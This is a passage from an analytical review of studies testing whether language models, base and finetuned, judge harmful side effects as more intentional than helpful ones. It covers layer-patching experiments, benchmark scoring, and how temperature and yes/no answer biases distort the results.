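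This is awkward for a theory on which more blame makes a yes proportionally more likely, but a defender has a good reply. A yes/no question imposes a threshold, and moderate blame may be enough to pass it. Blame and praise ratings also measure different things. A 3 for praise in the help version involves no blame at all, so the two versions may have differed widely in blame even though their ratings were close.

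Gemini Pro provides better evidence, at least about the help version. Its praise ratings varied more than people's did (a standard deviation of 1.65, against 1.41), but it always answered that the help was not intentional. Ngo and colleagues had traced people's denial that the help was intentional to how common the conduct seemed, and in one of their analyses the credit people gave mediated this effect. If credit had played the same role for Gemini Pro, the model should sometimes have called the help intentional in the runs where it gave more credit. The harm version doesn't allow this comparison because the models' blame ratings hardly varied (their standard deviation averaged 0.30, against 1.32 among people).

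Llama 2's results are harder to interpret. It assigned more blame than people did, yet its judgments of intention differed the least between the harm and help stories. This would count against the blame theories if the model often labeled the harm unintentional. But if it also labeled the help intentional in most stories, its high praise and its answers on intention would fit a different rule, that anyone who deserves strong praise or blame acted intentionally.

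Almeida and colleagues also fitted one statistical model to the pooled answers of people and machines, and found that blame and praise ratings predicted the intention answer even after allowing for the version of the story. This does not show that blame drives the answer in language models, because the answers of GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 never varied within a version. Any link within a version must therefore come from the people and Llama 2. The calculation also looks unsound. One reported χ² value is about −3,368, but a properly fitted model cannot produce a negative one. They used logistic regression, which is known to break down when one factor perfectly separates yes from no, as the version did for three of the four models.

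Research on people gives further reason not to rely on blame to explain the effect. *What is the cognitive basis of the side-effect effect?* describes six experiments that compared blame with three other explanations, and the best was a shift in default attitudes. The default is the attitude that readers expect anyone to have towards an outcome. People expect others to oppose harming the environment, so a chairman who doesn't care is more favorable to the harm than he should be. They expect others to welcome helping it, so the same indifference makes him less favorable to the help than he should be. This kind of account could apply to a language model that had learned from text which attitudes are normal, even if nothing in the model resembles a desire to blame.

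The order of the questions complicates these comparisons. If the blame rating was still in the text when the model answered about intention, a 6 for blame may have made a yes more likely. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, found signs that earlier answers influenced later ones in OpenAI's older GPT-3.5. When they reversed the order of the answer options in a political questionnaire, the model switched from calling itself strongly conservative to calling itself strongly liberal, and its later answers about moral values moved closer to those of human liberals. They compared this to rationalizing a choice after making it. The German survey also asked about blame first, so the order doesn't undermine the comparison with those respondents. But these data don't show how the four models would have answered the intention question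 alone.

### From one story to a general tendency

Almeida and colleagues showed that three models' answers divided perfectly between the two versions of one story under one set of instructions. The claim that language models have the side-effect effect is much broader, because it implies that they would show the same difference between other harmful and helpful side effects, including ones nobody has written about. Running the same story a hundred times cannot establish that.

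The choice of story makes the problem worse because Knobe's chairman appears in many papers, textbooks and web pages, often alongside the results. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research for AI researchers published six years before the four models were released, quotes from the story and gives the 82% and 23% figures. OpenAI and Google describe the training data of GPT-4 and Gemini Pro only in broad terms, but both datasets include material from the internet, so they probably include the story.

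A model that had learned the finding could pass the test by giving the majority human answer every time. It would then call the harm intentional in 100% of its answers and the help intentional in 0%, as three of the models did, whereas a model that reproduced the spread of human answers would give about 82% and 23%. But a model that had never seen the story would also answer uniformly if it applied a consistent rule about harm and help, so the intention answers cannot be used to tell these explanations apart.

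Almeida and colleagues raise this objection and concede that it applies to the chairman story, but they reply with results from their other experiments. In one, the models judged whether it was forbidden, permissible or obligatory to deceive someone, in stories from a then-unpublished manuscript. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time in six of nine cases, and its average judgments had a correlation of 0.96 with people's. A model can therefore give uniform, humanlike answers to material it has probably not memorized.

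Their experiment on hindsight bears more directly on side effects, because it also varied whether an outcome was bad. People and models judged someone who had taken a risk in a story that ended either badly or without incident. A bad ending led people to rate the person as more negligent and more blameworthy, and to think the bad outcome had been more likely all along. In three of the four models, the ending had a larger effect on every one of these judgments, with values of *d* from 1.43 to 5.97, compared with a maximum of 0.83 in people. Low variation in the models' answers inflates those figures. Still, the stories came from a 2023 paper that had had little time to spread online, so the models are unlikely to have been repeating a famous result.

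These experiments weaken the objection but don't remove it. They show that the models could respond to bad outcomes in stories they hadn't memorized, but a model that does this could still answer the chairman story from memory. However, publication does not guarantee that a model will copy the human result. Almeida and colleagues also used a causation experiment published in 2017. When either of two people's actions would have been enough to set off a motion detector, human participants judged a person to be less of a cause if that person had broken a rule, while GPT-4 and Gemini Pro treated the rule-breaker as more of a cause. But that study is far less famous than Knobe's, so a model had fewer chances to learn its result.

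In a second version of the hindsight experiment, Almeida and colleagues showed GPT-4 the bad and the harmless ending together. The outcome no longer had a significant effect on its ratings of probability, recklessness or negligence, though it still affected blame and punishment. People's answers moved in the same direction. Almeida and colleagues did not run this test with the chairman story. Díaz and colleagues found that people who see both versions of that story still give opposite answers. It is unknown whether GPT-4 would too, since each run included only one version. If its answers had converged, they would have looked more like a reaction to a single bad outcome than a settled way of using the word "intentionally".

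### Other tests, and newer models

Park and colleagues had already given the chairman story to GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003), with 520 runs for each version of the story. They asked for a yes or no about intention and a rating of blame or praise, but they dropped the story from their main analysis because the ratings hardly varied. They discuss only its blame and praise results, which add little about intention. Another test is attributed to Slobodenyuk (2024), but web searches turn up no copy, so its findings cannot be included here. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) tests for the effect in the Llama, Mistral and Gemma model families and reports that it is weaker in base models than in finetuned ones.

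In the most recent work to use the story, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) built *HumanStudy-Bench*, a benchmark that recreates 12 well-known human experiments, including Knobe's, so that language models can take part under the original conditions. They ran ten models with four designs for the simulated participant, which can include a role, a demographic profile or a backstory. The chairman story again comes with a yes/no question about intention and a rating of blame or praise from 0 to 6.

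Liu and colleagues score each model in two ways. One score is the probability that the human data and the model's data support the same conclusion about whether an effect exists:

*A* = π<sub>h</sub>π<sub>a</sub> + (1 − π<sub>h</sub>)(1 − π<sub>a</sub>)

Here π<sub>h</sub> is the probability, given the human data, that the effect is real, and π<sub>a</sub> is the same probability given the model's data. The full version also penalizes an effect in the wrong direction. For the chairman story, π<sub>h</sub> is practically 1, so *A* is nearly equal to π<sub>a</sub>. A model that answers 100% and 0% would get almost full marks, and so would one that answers 82% and 23%. The other score compares the sizes of the effects, so the first model would lose marks on it for showing a larger effect than people do. A high *A* on this story therefore means only that a model's answers differ reliably between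 the versions in the same direction as people's.

Across all 12 experiments, the models' agreement with people was limited and inconsistent. Their answers tended to cluster at opposite extremes where human answers gathered around a middle value. Larger models were not reliably closer to people than smaller ones. Because these results cover the whole set, they do not establish how any model judged the chairman, but they suggest that the extreme answers of 2023 were not just a defect of early models.

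The design of the simulated participant also made a large difference, even with the same underlying model. Whether a model shows the side-effect effect may therefore depend on whom it is asked to be. Almeida and colleagues told their models that they were artificial intelligences. A model given the profile of a 40-year-old teacher has the different task of predicting what such a person would say, and it could do that well by drawing on Knobe's result.

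A limited search found no published intention ratings for the chairman story from models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Results from models told not to explain themselves are a poor guide to what those ratings would be. Reasoning could shrink the gap between the two versions if the model distinguishes what the chairman foresaw from what he was trying to do and then answers no to both. It could also leave the gap at 100 points if the model recognizes the story and repeats the usual finding. A new story about an unfamiliar side effect would make the second outcome less likely. Asking about intention without asking about blame first would remove the other main doubt about the 2023 results.

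## Base models, finetuned models and the origin of the effect

The models that gave uniform answers to the chairman story in 2023 were all finetuned, so those tests could not show when in training the pattern arose. If a base model rates harm as more intentional than help, it must have learned the difference from the text it was trained on. If only the finetuned version does, finetuning is the more likely cause.

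Bianca Raimondi, Daniela Dalbagno and Maurizio Gabbrielli compared base and finetuned models in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*. They conclude that the side-effect effect arises during finetuning, that specific layers encode it, and that intervening in those layers can remove it without retraining the model. Their evidence for the first claim is suggestive, but supporting the other two requires a different experiment.

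### Eighty stories and 283 runs

Raimondi and colleagues used three families of models with publicly downloadable parameters: Meta's Llama, Mistral AI's Mistral and Google's Gemma. Their main tests were on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and gemma-2-9b, where the last number is the size in billions of parameters. They later added two smaller models and a larger one, and ran a base and a finetuned version of every model.

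The 80 stories, 40 harmful and 40 helpful, came from the brain-scanning experiment by Ngo and colleagues. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The prompt asked for a number from 0 to 10 to indicate whether Bill intentionally caused the babies' deaths, and ended with "Answer:".

Zucchelli's (2018) doctoral thesis, *Does intentionality decision-making depend on who you are?*, used some of the same material and includes the helpful counterpart to this story. In that version, Robyn releases an invention to meet a deadline, knowing that it will help toddlers and not caring. Ngo and colleagues deliberately varied the names and details between stories so that people in the scanner couldn't guess what was coming. But the outcomes also differ in size, since the harmful story involves a death and the helpful one an unspecified benefit.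 In Zucchelli's data, people gave higher intention ratings overall when lives or health were at stake, so part of the gap in ratings for a pair like this may come from the size of the outcome rather than whether it is good or bad.

Each model rated every story 283 times. For each run, Raimondi and colleagues picked a temperature at random between 0.85 and 1.15 to make the answers vary. They then averaged twice. If *I*<sub>i,t</sub> is the rating of story *i* in run *t*, the average for one kind of story in one run is

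*ν*<sub>t</sub> = (1/40) Σ<sub>i</sub> *I*<sub>i,t</sub>

and the average over all runs is

*μ* = (1/283) Σ<sub>t</sub> *ν*<sub>t</sub>

The harm–help gap is again Δ = *μ*<sub>harm</sub> − *μ*<sub>help</sub>, and its largest possible value on this scale is 10.

The number 283 matches the number of participants in Ngo and colleagues' first experiment, but they rated longer versions of only 30 stories, on a scale from 1 to 8. Raimondi and colleagues took their human ratings on the 0–10 scale from *Intentionality attribution and emotion* (Zucchelli, Starita and colleagues, 2019), using the answers of 22 participants to 20 of the 80 stories.

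| Respondent | Harm | Help | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 3.63 | 3.68 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, finetuned | 6.97 | 5.27 | 1.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, finetuned | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 |
| Mistral-7B, finetuned | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| gemma-2-2b, base | 3.56 | 3.65 | −0.09 |
| gemma-2-2b, finetuned | 7.76 | 4.68 | 3.08 |
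| gemma-2-9b, base | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 |
| gemma-2-9b, finetuned | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| gemma-2-27b, base | 4.83 | 4.44 | 0.39 |
| gemma-2-27b, finetuned | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |
| 22 people (Zucchelli and colleagues, 2019) | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |

In every pair, the finetuned model has a much larger gap between its harm and help ratings than its base model. Five of the six finetuned models also rate the help as more intentional, on average, than their base models do, and four of them put it above the midpoint of the scale. Those four tend to rate both kinds of side effect as intentional, harm more so than help. Only gemma-2-27b comes close to the sharp split in Knobe's data, with harm near the top of the scale and help well below the midpoint.

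Raimondi and colleagues suggest that finetuning amplifies the effect more in larger models because they absorb abstract moral ideas better. Only the Gemma models fit this. The Llama gap was 1.70 at one billion parameters and 1.60 at eight billion. Between gemma-2-9b and gemma-2-27b, the gap grew because the rating for help fell from 6.09 to 3.76. The rating for harm was already almost 10 in the smaller model, so a story about deliberate harm could hardly score higher.

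These differences are statistically significant by a wide margin, but the tests treat each run as if it were a participant. Even base gemma-2-9b's modest gap of 0.51 is about ten standard errors above zero. As with repeated runs of the chairman story, this precision doesn't extend to new stories, because the gap may vary widely between pairs of stories, which the averages don't show.

The results for the two smallest models also contain an error somewhere. The gaps for the base versions differ by 0.04, which the published tests report as statistically significant, while the gaps for the finetuned versions differ by 1.38, which they report as not significant (*p* = 0.291). Given the published standard deviations, a difference of 1.38 over 283 runs could not produce a *p*-value that high. The main comparison doesn't depend on these two models, but their results are not sound evidence for claims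 about model size.

### Whether the base models did the task

The base models' averages all lie between 3.55 and 5.59, with almost no difference between harm and help. Raimondi and colleagues take this to mean that the effect is absent before finetuning. It could also mean that the ratings did not reflect judgments of the stories, since many numbers are plausible continuations after "Answer:", whatever happens in the story.

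A program that ignored the story and picked a whole number from 0 to 10 at random would average about 5 for both harm and help, so its gap would be close to zero. Its averages over 40 stories would vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the three main base models this standard deviation was between 0.59 and 0.62, so their ratings were at least as erratic. The models may not have answered at random, since real judgments could also vary this much between runs, and the small but reliable gaps for Llama and Gemma suggest that the stories had some influence. But a near-zero gap in ratings this noisy is weak evidence about how a model judges intention.

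Starita, Degni and colleagues addressed the same difficulty in a recent study of people with brain damage, *Lesion to the vmPFC abolishes intentionality (mis)attribution in the Knobe effect*. They gave 20 of the stories to 11 patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and to 23 healthy adults. The healthy adults' intentionality ratings averaged 8.69 for harm and 6.18 for help. The patients' ratings averaged 6.98 and 6.25, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. This conflicts with the earlier finding that such patients show the usual asymmetry, but that finding came from only two stories and yes/no answers.

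To check that the patients had followed the stories, Starita and colleagues also asked everyone to rate how negative or positive each scenario was. The patients could tell the harmful stories from the helpful ones, so they understood what had happened, but they did not rate the harm as more intentional than the help. Compared with the healthy adults, they rated the harm as less intentional and the help as about equally intentional.

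The experiment on language models has no such control. Researchers could add one by asking the base model whether the gadget harms or helps the babies, or by having it rate clear cases, in which an agent either sets out to cause the outcome or has no idea that it will happen. If the base model rated the first kind of case near 10 and the second near 0, but still showed no gap between harmful and helpful foreseen side effects, that would be good evidence that the effect is absent. Ratings of about 5 for every case would be uninformative. Putting a few answered questions before the story would also help, because a base model tends to continue patterns in the prompt, but these examples would have to avoid the harm–help asymmetry themselves.

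This doubt is much smaller for the finetuned models. Their ratings were steadier in the main tests and moved well away from the middle of the scale, so they were evidently responding to something in the stories. The experiment therefore supports the claim that these finetuned models rate foreseen harm as more intentional than foreseen help. How much of that difference finetuning created depends on the ratings the base models would have given if they had understood the question.

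### Which people the models resemble

The human gap of 3.15 comes from an unusual sample. Zucchelli and colleagues (2019) tested whether emotion drives the effect by comparing people with low and high alexithymia, a personality trait that involves difficulty in recognizing and describing one's own feelings. According to Zucchelli's thesis, which appears to describe the same experiment, 200 students filled in a questionnaire, and the researchers recruited 22 with very low scores and 22 with high ones. Leaving out everyone in between made sense for studying alexithymia, but it makes the gap a poor yardstick for what people in general think.

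Both groups had 22 members, so we can't tell from the sample size which one supplied the human averages. The average of 7.62 would fit the high-scoring group better. For harms that didn't threaten anyone's life or health, the low-scoring group averaged 7.88 and the high-scoring group 6.19. Ratings were higher overall for the more severe stories, so the low-scoring group's average for all ten harms should be above 7.88. This is only an inference from incomplete averages, but if it is right, the supposedly typical human gap comes from people selected for difficulty with emotions, the group in which Zucchelli and colleagues found a reduced effect.

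Starita and colleagues provide a second human comparison: healthy adults, who were older (mean age about 57), showed a gap of 2.51 on the same kind of scale. Finetuned Llama and Mistral have gaps smaller than both human gaps. The 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models exceed both, and gemma-2-27b's gap is about twice the larger human gap. More exact comparisons depend on which human group is used.

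Both human groups rated 20 stories, half of them about life or health, whereas the models rated all 80. When Ngo and colleagues gave all 80 to volunteers in a scanner, the asymmetry was weaker than in their other two experiments, which they attribute partly to larger differences between individuals. The average human asymmetry across all 80 stories might therefore be smaller than either figure. A fair comparison would restrict the models to the same 20 stories.

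### How layer patching works

Raimondi and colleagues also examined the models' internal states. All of the models are transformers, which represent each token as a long list of numbers and pass these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adds values to these numbers, partly by drawing on other tokens in the text, and after the last layer the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token. The lists after a given layer are the model's internal state, which researchers call the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have 32 layers, and gemma-2-9b has 42.

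They first measured how far the internal state differs between the two kinds of story. For each layer *l*, they averaged the state over the harmful stories and over the helpful ones and took the absolute difference:

*δ*<sub>l</sub> = |mean state<sub>harm</sub> − mean state<sub>help</sub>|

In the base models, *δ* was small at every layer. In the finetuned models it was large in the middle and later layers, which Raimondi and colleagues take as a sign that those layers encode the side-effect effect. But *δ* is calculated without intention ratings. Stories about dying babies and stories about thriving toddlers differ in vocabulary, subject and emotional tone, and any of these differences could separate the averages. *δ* could also be large in a model that represented how bad an outcome was but didn't use this to judge intention.

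Layer patching is a more direct test because it changes the model's internal state and measures any change in the rating. The procedure for a chosen layer *l* is as follows.

1. Run a story through the base model and save its internal state after layer *l*.
2. Run the same story through the finetuned model, and when it reaches layer *l*, overwrite its state with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers of the finetuned model continue from there and produce a rating.
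4. Repeat this for all 80 stories, and subtract the mean rating for help from the mean rating for harm. The result is Δ for layer *l*.
5. Start again with the next layer, until every layer has its own Δ.

The base and finetuned versions have the same architecture and divide text into the same tokens, so a state taken from one can be inserted into the other. The insertion leaves the parameters unchanged and affects the model only while it processes that story.

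Patching the most effective layer reduced the gap from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral-7B and from 3.83 to 0.03 in gemma-2-9b. Raimondi and colleagues conclude that patching one critical layer is enough to eliminate the effect, and compare the method to surgery.

### What the patch replaces

The patch is a large change, although the comparison with surgery suggests a small, precise one. Later layers receive everything from earlier layers through the internal state, so overwriting that state after layer 15 discards everything that finetuning changed in layers 1 to 15. The patched model is the base model up to layer *l* and the finetuned model after it.

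This makes a drop in the gap unsurprising. Patching after the last layer gives a hybrid that is the base model except for the final conversion of the state into probabilities, so its gap should be close to the base model's. Patching before the first layer gives practically the finetuned model, with the full gap. The gap has to shrink somewhere in between, even if finetuning spread the effect evenly over every layer, so finding a layer at which it nearly vanishes does not show that the effect is located there.

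The position of the best layer would not settle the matter either. If the gap vanishes with a patch a third of the way through Llama, about 20 finetuned layers still follow the patch, including the middle and later ones that are supposed to encode the effect. At least in this hybrid, the changes that finetuning made to those layers could then not produce the gap without something that the finetuned model computes earlier. If the gap vanishes only with a patch near the end, the hybrid is almost the base model, so one would expect a small gap anyway.

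A better use of the same procedure would compare neighboring layers. Patching after layer 10 and patching after layer 11 give two hybrids that differ only in whether layer 11 comes from the base or the finetuned model. If Δ drops steeply between them, finetuning's changes to layer 11 matter a lot, given the layers around it. One could also run the patch in reverse, inserting the finetuned model's state into the base model, to see at which layer the gap appears. Another option is to replace the parameters of only one layer, leaving finetuning's other changes in place.

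The figures of 0.00 and 0.03 are also partly a result of selection. They are the best results from 32 or 42 layers, and the same stories were used to choose the layer and to report the result. With that many layers, some values will be close to zero by chance. In all three models, the patched gap was smaller than the base model's gap, which was 0.24 for Llama, 0.06 for Mistral and 0.51 for Gemma. If patching simply restored the base model's way of judging, the two gaps should be about the same. Choosing the layer with half of the stories and measuring Δ with the other half would address the selection problem.

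### What else the patch removes

If patching discards much of finetuning, it should also undo changes unrelated to intention. Raimondi and colleagues checked for damage with four standard tests and report minor losses of around 1%. That figure is an average, and the separate results for two of the tests, MMLU and TruthfulQA, are more informative. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids repeating common misconceptions.

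| Model | Test | Base | Finetuned | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 63.4% | 68.1% | 64.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | 45.1% | 54.1% | 53.4% |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 59.5% | 53.4% | 59.3% |
| Mistral-7B | TruthfulQA | 42.6% | 55.9% | 46.1% |
| gemma-2-9b | MMLU | 69.0% | 71.9% | 69.7% |
| gemma-2-9b | TruthfulQA | 45.4% | 60.2% | 55.4% |

Patched Mistral lost almost 10 points on TruthfulQA, about three quarters of its gain from finetuning. Its average over the four tests hardly changed because its MMLU score rose by 6 points and its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, rose by 3. Finetuning had lowered both of those scores, so the rises and the TruthfulQA loss have the same cause, which is that patching moved the model most of the way back to the base model.

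The other two models did much the same on MMLU, where patching reversed roughly four fifths of the change from finetuning. On TruthfulQA, Llama kept nearly all of its gain and Gemma kept about two thirds. Patching therefore did not erase finetuning altogether, but it clearly removed far more than the Knobe effect.

Good scores on such tests also don't show that a patched model can still answer the intention question. Base Llama scored 63% on MMLU, but its intention ratings were close to what random numbers would give. A model can know a lot and still fail to give a meaningful rating from 0 to 10, and the patch may have damaged its ability to do so.

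The patching experiments did not test whether patched models still respond to stated intent. In all 80 stories the agent knows about the side effect and doesn't care about it, so there are no stories in which the agent wants the harm or is unaware of it. A patched model that rated every story 5, whatever the agent was trying to do, would have a gap of zero and count as a complete success. The published patching results include only the gaps between average harm and help ratings, not the averages themselves, so readers cannot tell whether harm ratings fell, help ratings rose, or both moved toward the middle.

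Adding two kinds of story would show whether patching removes only the asymmetry or makes the intention ratings worse in general. In one, Bill releases the gadget *in order to* kill babies, and in the other he has no way of knowing that it will kill them. If a patched model still rated the first far above the second, and gave similar ratings to foreseen harm and foreseen help, the patch would have removed the asymmetry and kept the model's ability to judge intention. Until someone runs that test, the smaller gap could be a by-product of generally worse ratings.

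### How finetuning could produce the gap

If the difference between base and finetuned models is real, finetuning could produce it in several ways, and these have different consequences for anyone who tests models with such stories.

Finetuning might teach the asymmetry directly. People write example answers for the model to imitate and choose between pairs of its answers, and the model could learn their judgments of blame and intention from these examples and choices. Raimondi and colleagues favor this explanation. They cite *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2024), which reports that human-like cognitive biases emerge in models trained to follow instructions, and they regard the side-effect effect as another such bias.

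Alternatively, finetuning might only reveal an association that the base model had already learned. If the corpus counts described earlier are a fair guide, base models have seen "intentionally" paired with harmful acts far more often than with kind ones. But this association would show up in ratings only once the model had learned that a question followed by "Answer:" calls for a considered number. Because the base models did not understand the task, the lack of a gap in their ratings is only slight evidence against the explanation from word use. If they had understood it, the same result would be strong evidence against that explanation, at least for language models.

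Developers also train chat models to avoid assisting with harm, which could make a finetuned model react strongly to any story in which someone gets hurt. Gemma's average of 9.92 for harm would fit this explanation. If it is right, the model has no special rule about intention, and its ratings should rise just as sharply for almost any question that sounds like an accusation, such as one about blame, cruelty or recklessness. One could test this by asking the same models about something unrelated to the harm, such as whether Bill was in a hurry.

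Comparing a base model with a finished chat model cannot separate these accounts, because finetuning usually has several stages. Developers typically train the model first on example answers and then on people's preferences between answers. Raimondi and colleagues leave open which stage matters. If a developer publishes the model from each stage, researchers could give every version the same stories, along with clear cases to show when the model can do the task. If the gap appeared as soon as the model could rate clear cases correctly, the model had probably already learned it from text before finetuning. If the gap appeared only after training on preferences, the more likely source would be the people who compared the answers or the instructions they followed.

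## Answering habits of language models that hide or imitate the effect

Experimenters can infer how a model judges intention only from its answers, which also depend on habits unrelated to intention. A model may give one answer in every run, say "no" too readily, overlook a changed word or repeat a published result. Each habit can change the harm–help gap, and some can widen it in one experiment and close it in another.

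### One answer in every run

Park and colleagues found the correct-answer effect when they repeated 14 studies from *Many Labs 2* with GPT-3.5. They could analyze only eight, because in the other six at least 99% of the runs gave the same answer to a question the analysis depended on. Knobe's study was one of the six. All 520 runs of the harm version gave the chairman the most blame possible on a seven-point scale, and 516 of the 520 runs of the help version gave him the most praise.

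These answers appear to show no asymmetry, since mean blame was 7.00 and mean praise 6.96. When Park and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, blame stayed at the top of the scale in 94% of runs, but 96% of runs of the help version gave no praise. The gap between blame and praise rose from 0.04 points to about 5.4, and *d* rose from about 0.1 to above 4, although the story was the same. In both orders the model usually picked the praise option listed last. The order of the options therefore seems to have determined the praise rating but had little effect on the blame rating. A researcher who used only the first order would have reported no asymmetry.

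Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to other moral questions could also change when "(A)" and "(B)" replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2".

Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, gave the same 14 studies to four finetuned models at several temperatures, with 1,000 responses for each setting. They wanted to know whether models could predict which findings hold up in people. A finding counted as replicated if the model's answers showed a statistically significant effect in the original direction. If the answers did not vary at all, no effect size could exist, and Saynova and colleagues counted the finding as a failure. The values of *d* for the side-effect study were:

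| Model | Temperature 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.12 | 21.55 | 10.39 | not tested |
| Llama 3 8B | none | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 4.23 | 1.80 | 1.70 | unusable answers |
| Mistral 7B | 6.36 | 4.38 | 3.04 | unusable answers |

The published results list two values for Qwen at 0.5 and none at 0.1, so the 4.23 presumably belongs to 0.1. The effect had the same direction as in humans in all twelve settings that produced a value. Saynova and colleagues describe the outcome as a judgment of intention, but they took their procedure from Park and colleagues, who had scored blame and praise, so it is unclear which of the two these numbers measure.

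The effect sizes are even harder to interpret. At the two lowest temperatures, 12 effects across all the studies exceeded 4.0, and five of them came from the side-effect study. No replication in *Many Labs 2* exceeded 2.0. (Saynova and colleagues say the same of the original studies, but Park and colleagues list an original value of 2.50 for a trolley dilemma.) Two means on a seven-point scale can differ by at most 6, so GPT-4o's *d* of 21.55 requires a standard deviation below 0.28, compared with about 1.8 among people. That *d* mainly reflects how little GPT-4o's answers varied. Similar values of *d* can also come from very different gaps between means. Qwen's 1.70 is close to the human 1.75, but a one-point gap with a standard deviation of 0.6 would produce nearly the same value as the human gap of more than three points.

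Llama's missing value at a temperature of 0.1 shows the opposite error. A model that always answered 7 for harm and 1 for help would have the largest possible gap, but its *d* would be undefined because the standard deviation is zero. The scoring rule would count this as a failed replication, just as it would for a model that always answered 4 to both. Lowering the temperature can therefore inflate *d* at first and then make it undefined, so that a strong effect is scored as a failure.

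Δ avoids the division by the standard deviation, but it still depends on temperature. A low temperature exaggerates the gap between the harm and help versions when the model leans towards different answers in the two, and hides it when the model leans towards the same answer in both. For example, if a model's score for "yes" is 1 higher than its score for "no" in the harm version and 1 lower in the help version, it says yes 73% and 27% of the time at a temperature of 1, and practically 100% and 0% at 0.1. If "yes" instead leads in both versions, by 2 for harm and 0.5 for help, the shares are 88% and 62% at a temperature of 1, and both exceed 99% at 0.1. Llama's effect was smaller at 0.5 than at 1.0, while Qwen's and Mistral's were larger, so Llama may have leaned towards the same answer in both versions.

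### A lean towards "no"

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that chat models tend to answer "no" to questions about moral dilemmas, even when the question is reworded so that "no" gives the opposite advice. Their first experiment compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 people, according to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. The people did not show this tendency. The models still showed it when the researchers rewrote the dilemmas and when they used everyday conflicts from Reddit. In a final comparison, the finetuned chat version of Llama 3.1 tended to answer "no", but the base version and Centaur, a version finetuned on data from psychology experiments, did not.

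A language model can lean towards answering "no" even when "no" expresses agreement. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models to classify legal texts. When he replaced a neutral choice between two options in English with a yes/no question, answers equivalent to "no" became between 31% and 203% more common, depending on the model. For Llama-3.1-8B, they rose from 14% to 41% of all answers. If the models tended to disagree, asking "Do you disagree that…?" should have made "no" less common, but four of the five still said it more often. Braun found no clear pattern in German and Polish, so this bias might not affect answers to a translated chairman story.

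The effect of such a lean on intention answers depends on how firmly the model judges each version. A simple way to work this out is

*p*(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* + *m*)))

where *θ* is how strongly the model's judgment favors "intentional" and *m* is its lean, which is negative if it favors the word "no". At zero, neither favors either answer. With an invented lean of −2, three models with different underlying judgments would answer as follows.

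| *θ* for harm, help | Yes without the lean | Yes with the lean | Δ in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 50%, 50% | 12%, 12% | 0, unchanged |
| 4, 0 | 98%, 50% | 88%, 12% | from 48 to 76 |
| 1, −1 | 73%, 27% | 27%, 5% | from 46 to 22 |

The first model has no view about either version, but its 12% for help falls between Knobe's 23% and the German survey's 7.5%, so a study that used only the help version would make it look much like people. The second model judges the harm intentional and is undecided about the help. The lean towards "no" hardly changes its answers about harm but turns its indecision about help into a denial, which makes the gap look much larger than the gap between its judgments. In the third model, the lean pushes both answers towards zero and hides half of a real gap. A constant lean cannot create a gap between two identical judgments, but it can change the size of a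 real one, so subtracting one version's result from the other's does not remove its influence.

In 2023, the three models always called the harm in the chairman story intentional and always denied that the help was. A bias towards answering "no" might have contributed to the denials, but it cannot explain the answers about harm. Because the models answered in numbers, a bias towards the word "no" may not have affected them.

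Newer models are not all biased in the same direction. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put 20 moral dilemmas to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in about 1.35 million trials, separately varying the question, the order of the options and the answer labels. Total bias runs from −1 to 1, where −1 means answering "no" to both "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?". Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91, of which −0.70 came from a bias towards the word "no" and −0.21 from a bias towards the option printed last. Huang could not decode all of this model's answers, so the direction of its bias is more certain than the exact figure.

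GPT-5.6 Luna had a total bias of only −0.08 at its lowest reasoning setting. But when A and B replaced yes and no, it favored the affirmative answer by 0.42, whichever letter stood for it. A similar preference on the intention question would raise "intentional" answers in both the harm and help versions. The model would then appear to share the human tendency to call the harm intentional, while any human-like tendency to call the help unintentional would be hidden. Reasoning reduced Sonnet 4.5's bias by 0.70, but about half of Luna's preference for the affirmative answer remained at its highest tested setting. Huang asked about approval, so these figures do not directly apply to intention, and the preference has to be measured again for that question.

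Huang also found that the bias was largest where a model was close to undecided and nearly vanished where it was firmly decided. Clear cases of deliberate or unforeseen harm are therefore a poor check for this habit, since a model might answer them correctly and still default to "no" when the harm is merely foreseen. Also asking whether the chairman acted *un*intentionally would expose a strong bias toward "no", since answering "no" to both questions is hard to defend. But some people in the studies on cancelling the effect accepted both answers, which suggests that the two questions may not be exact opposites for everyone.

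### Ratings that barely change when the meaning does

The harm and help versions of a story share almost all their words. If a model responds mainly to the shared wording, the gap between its ratings will be small, even if it would judge the two outcomes differently in stories that looked less similar.

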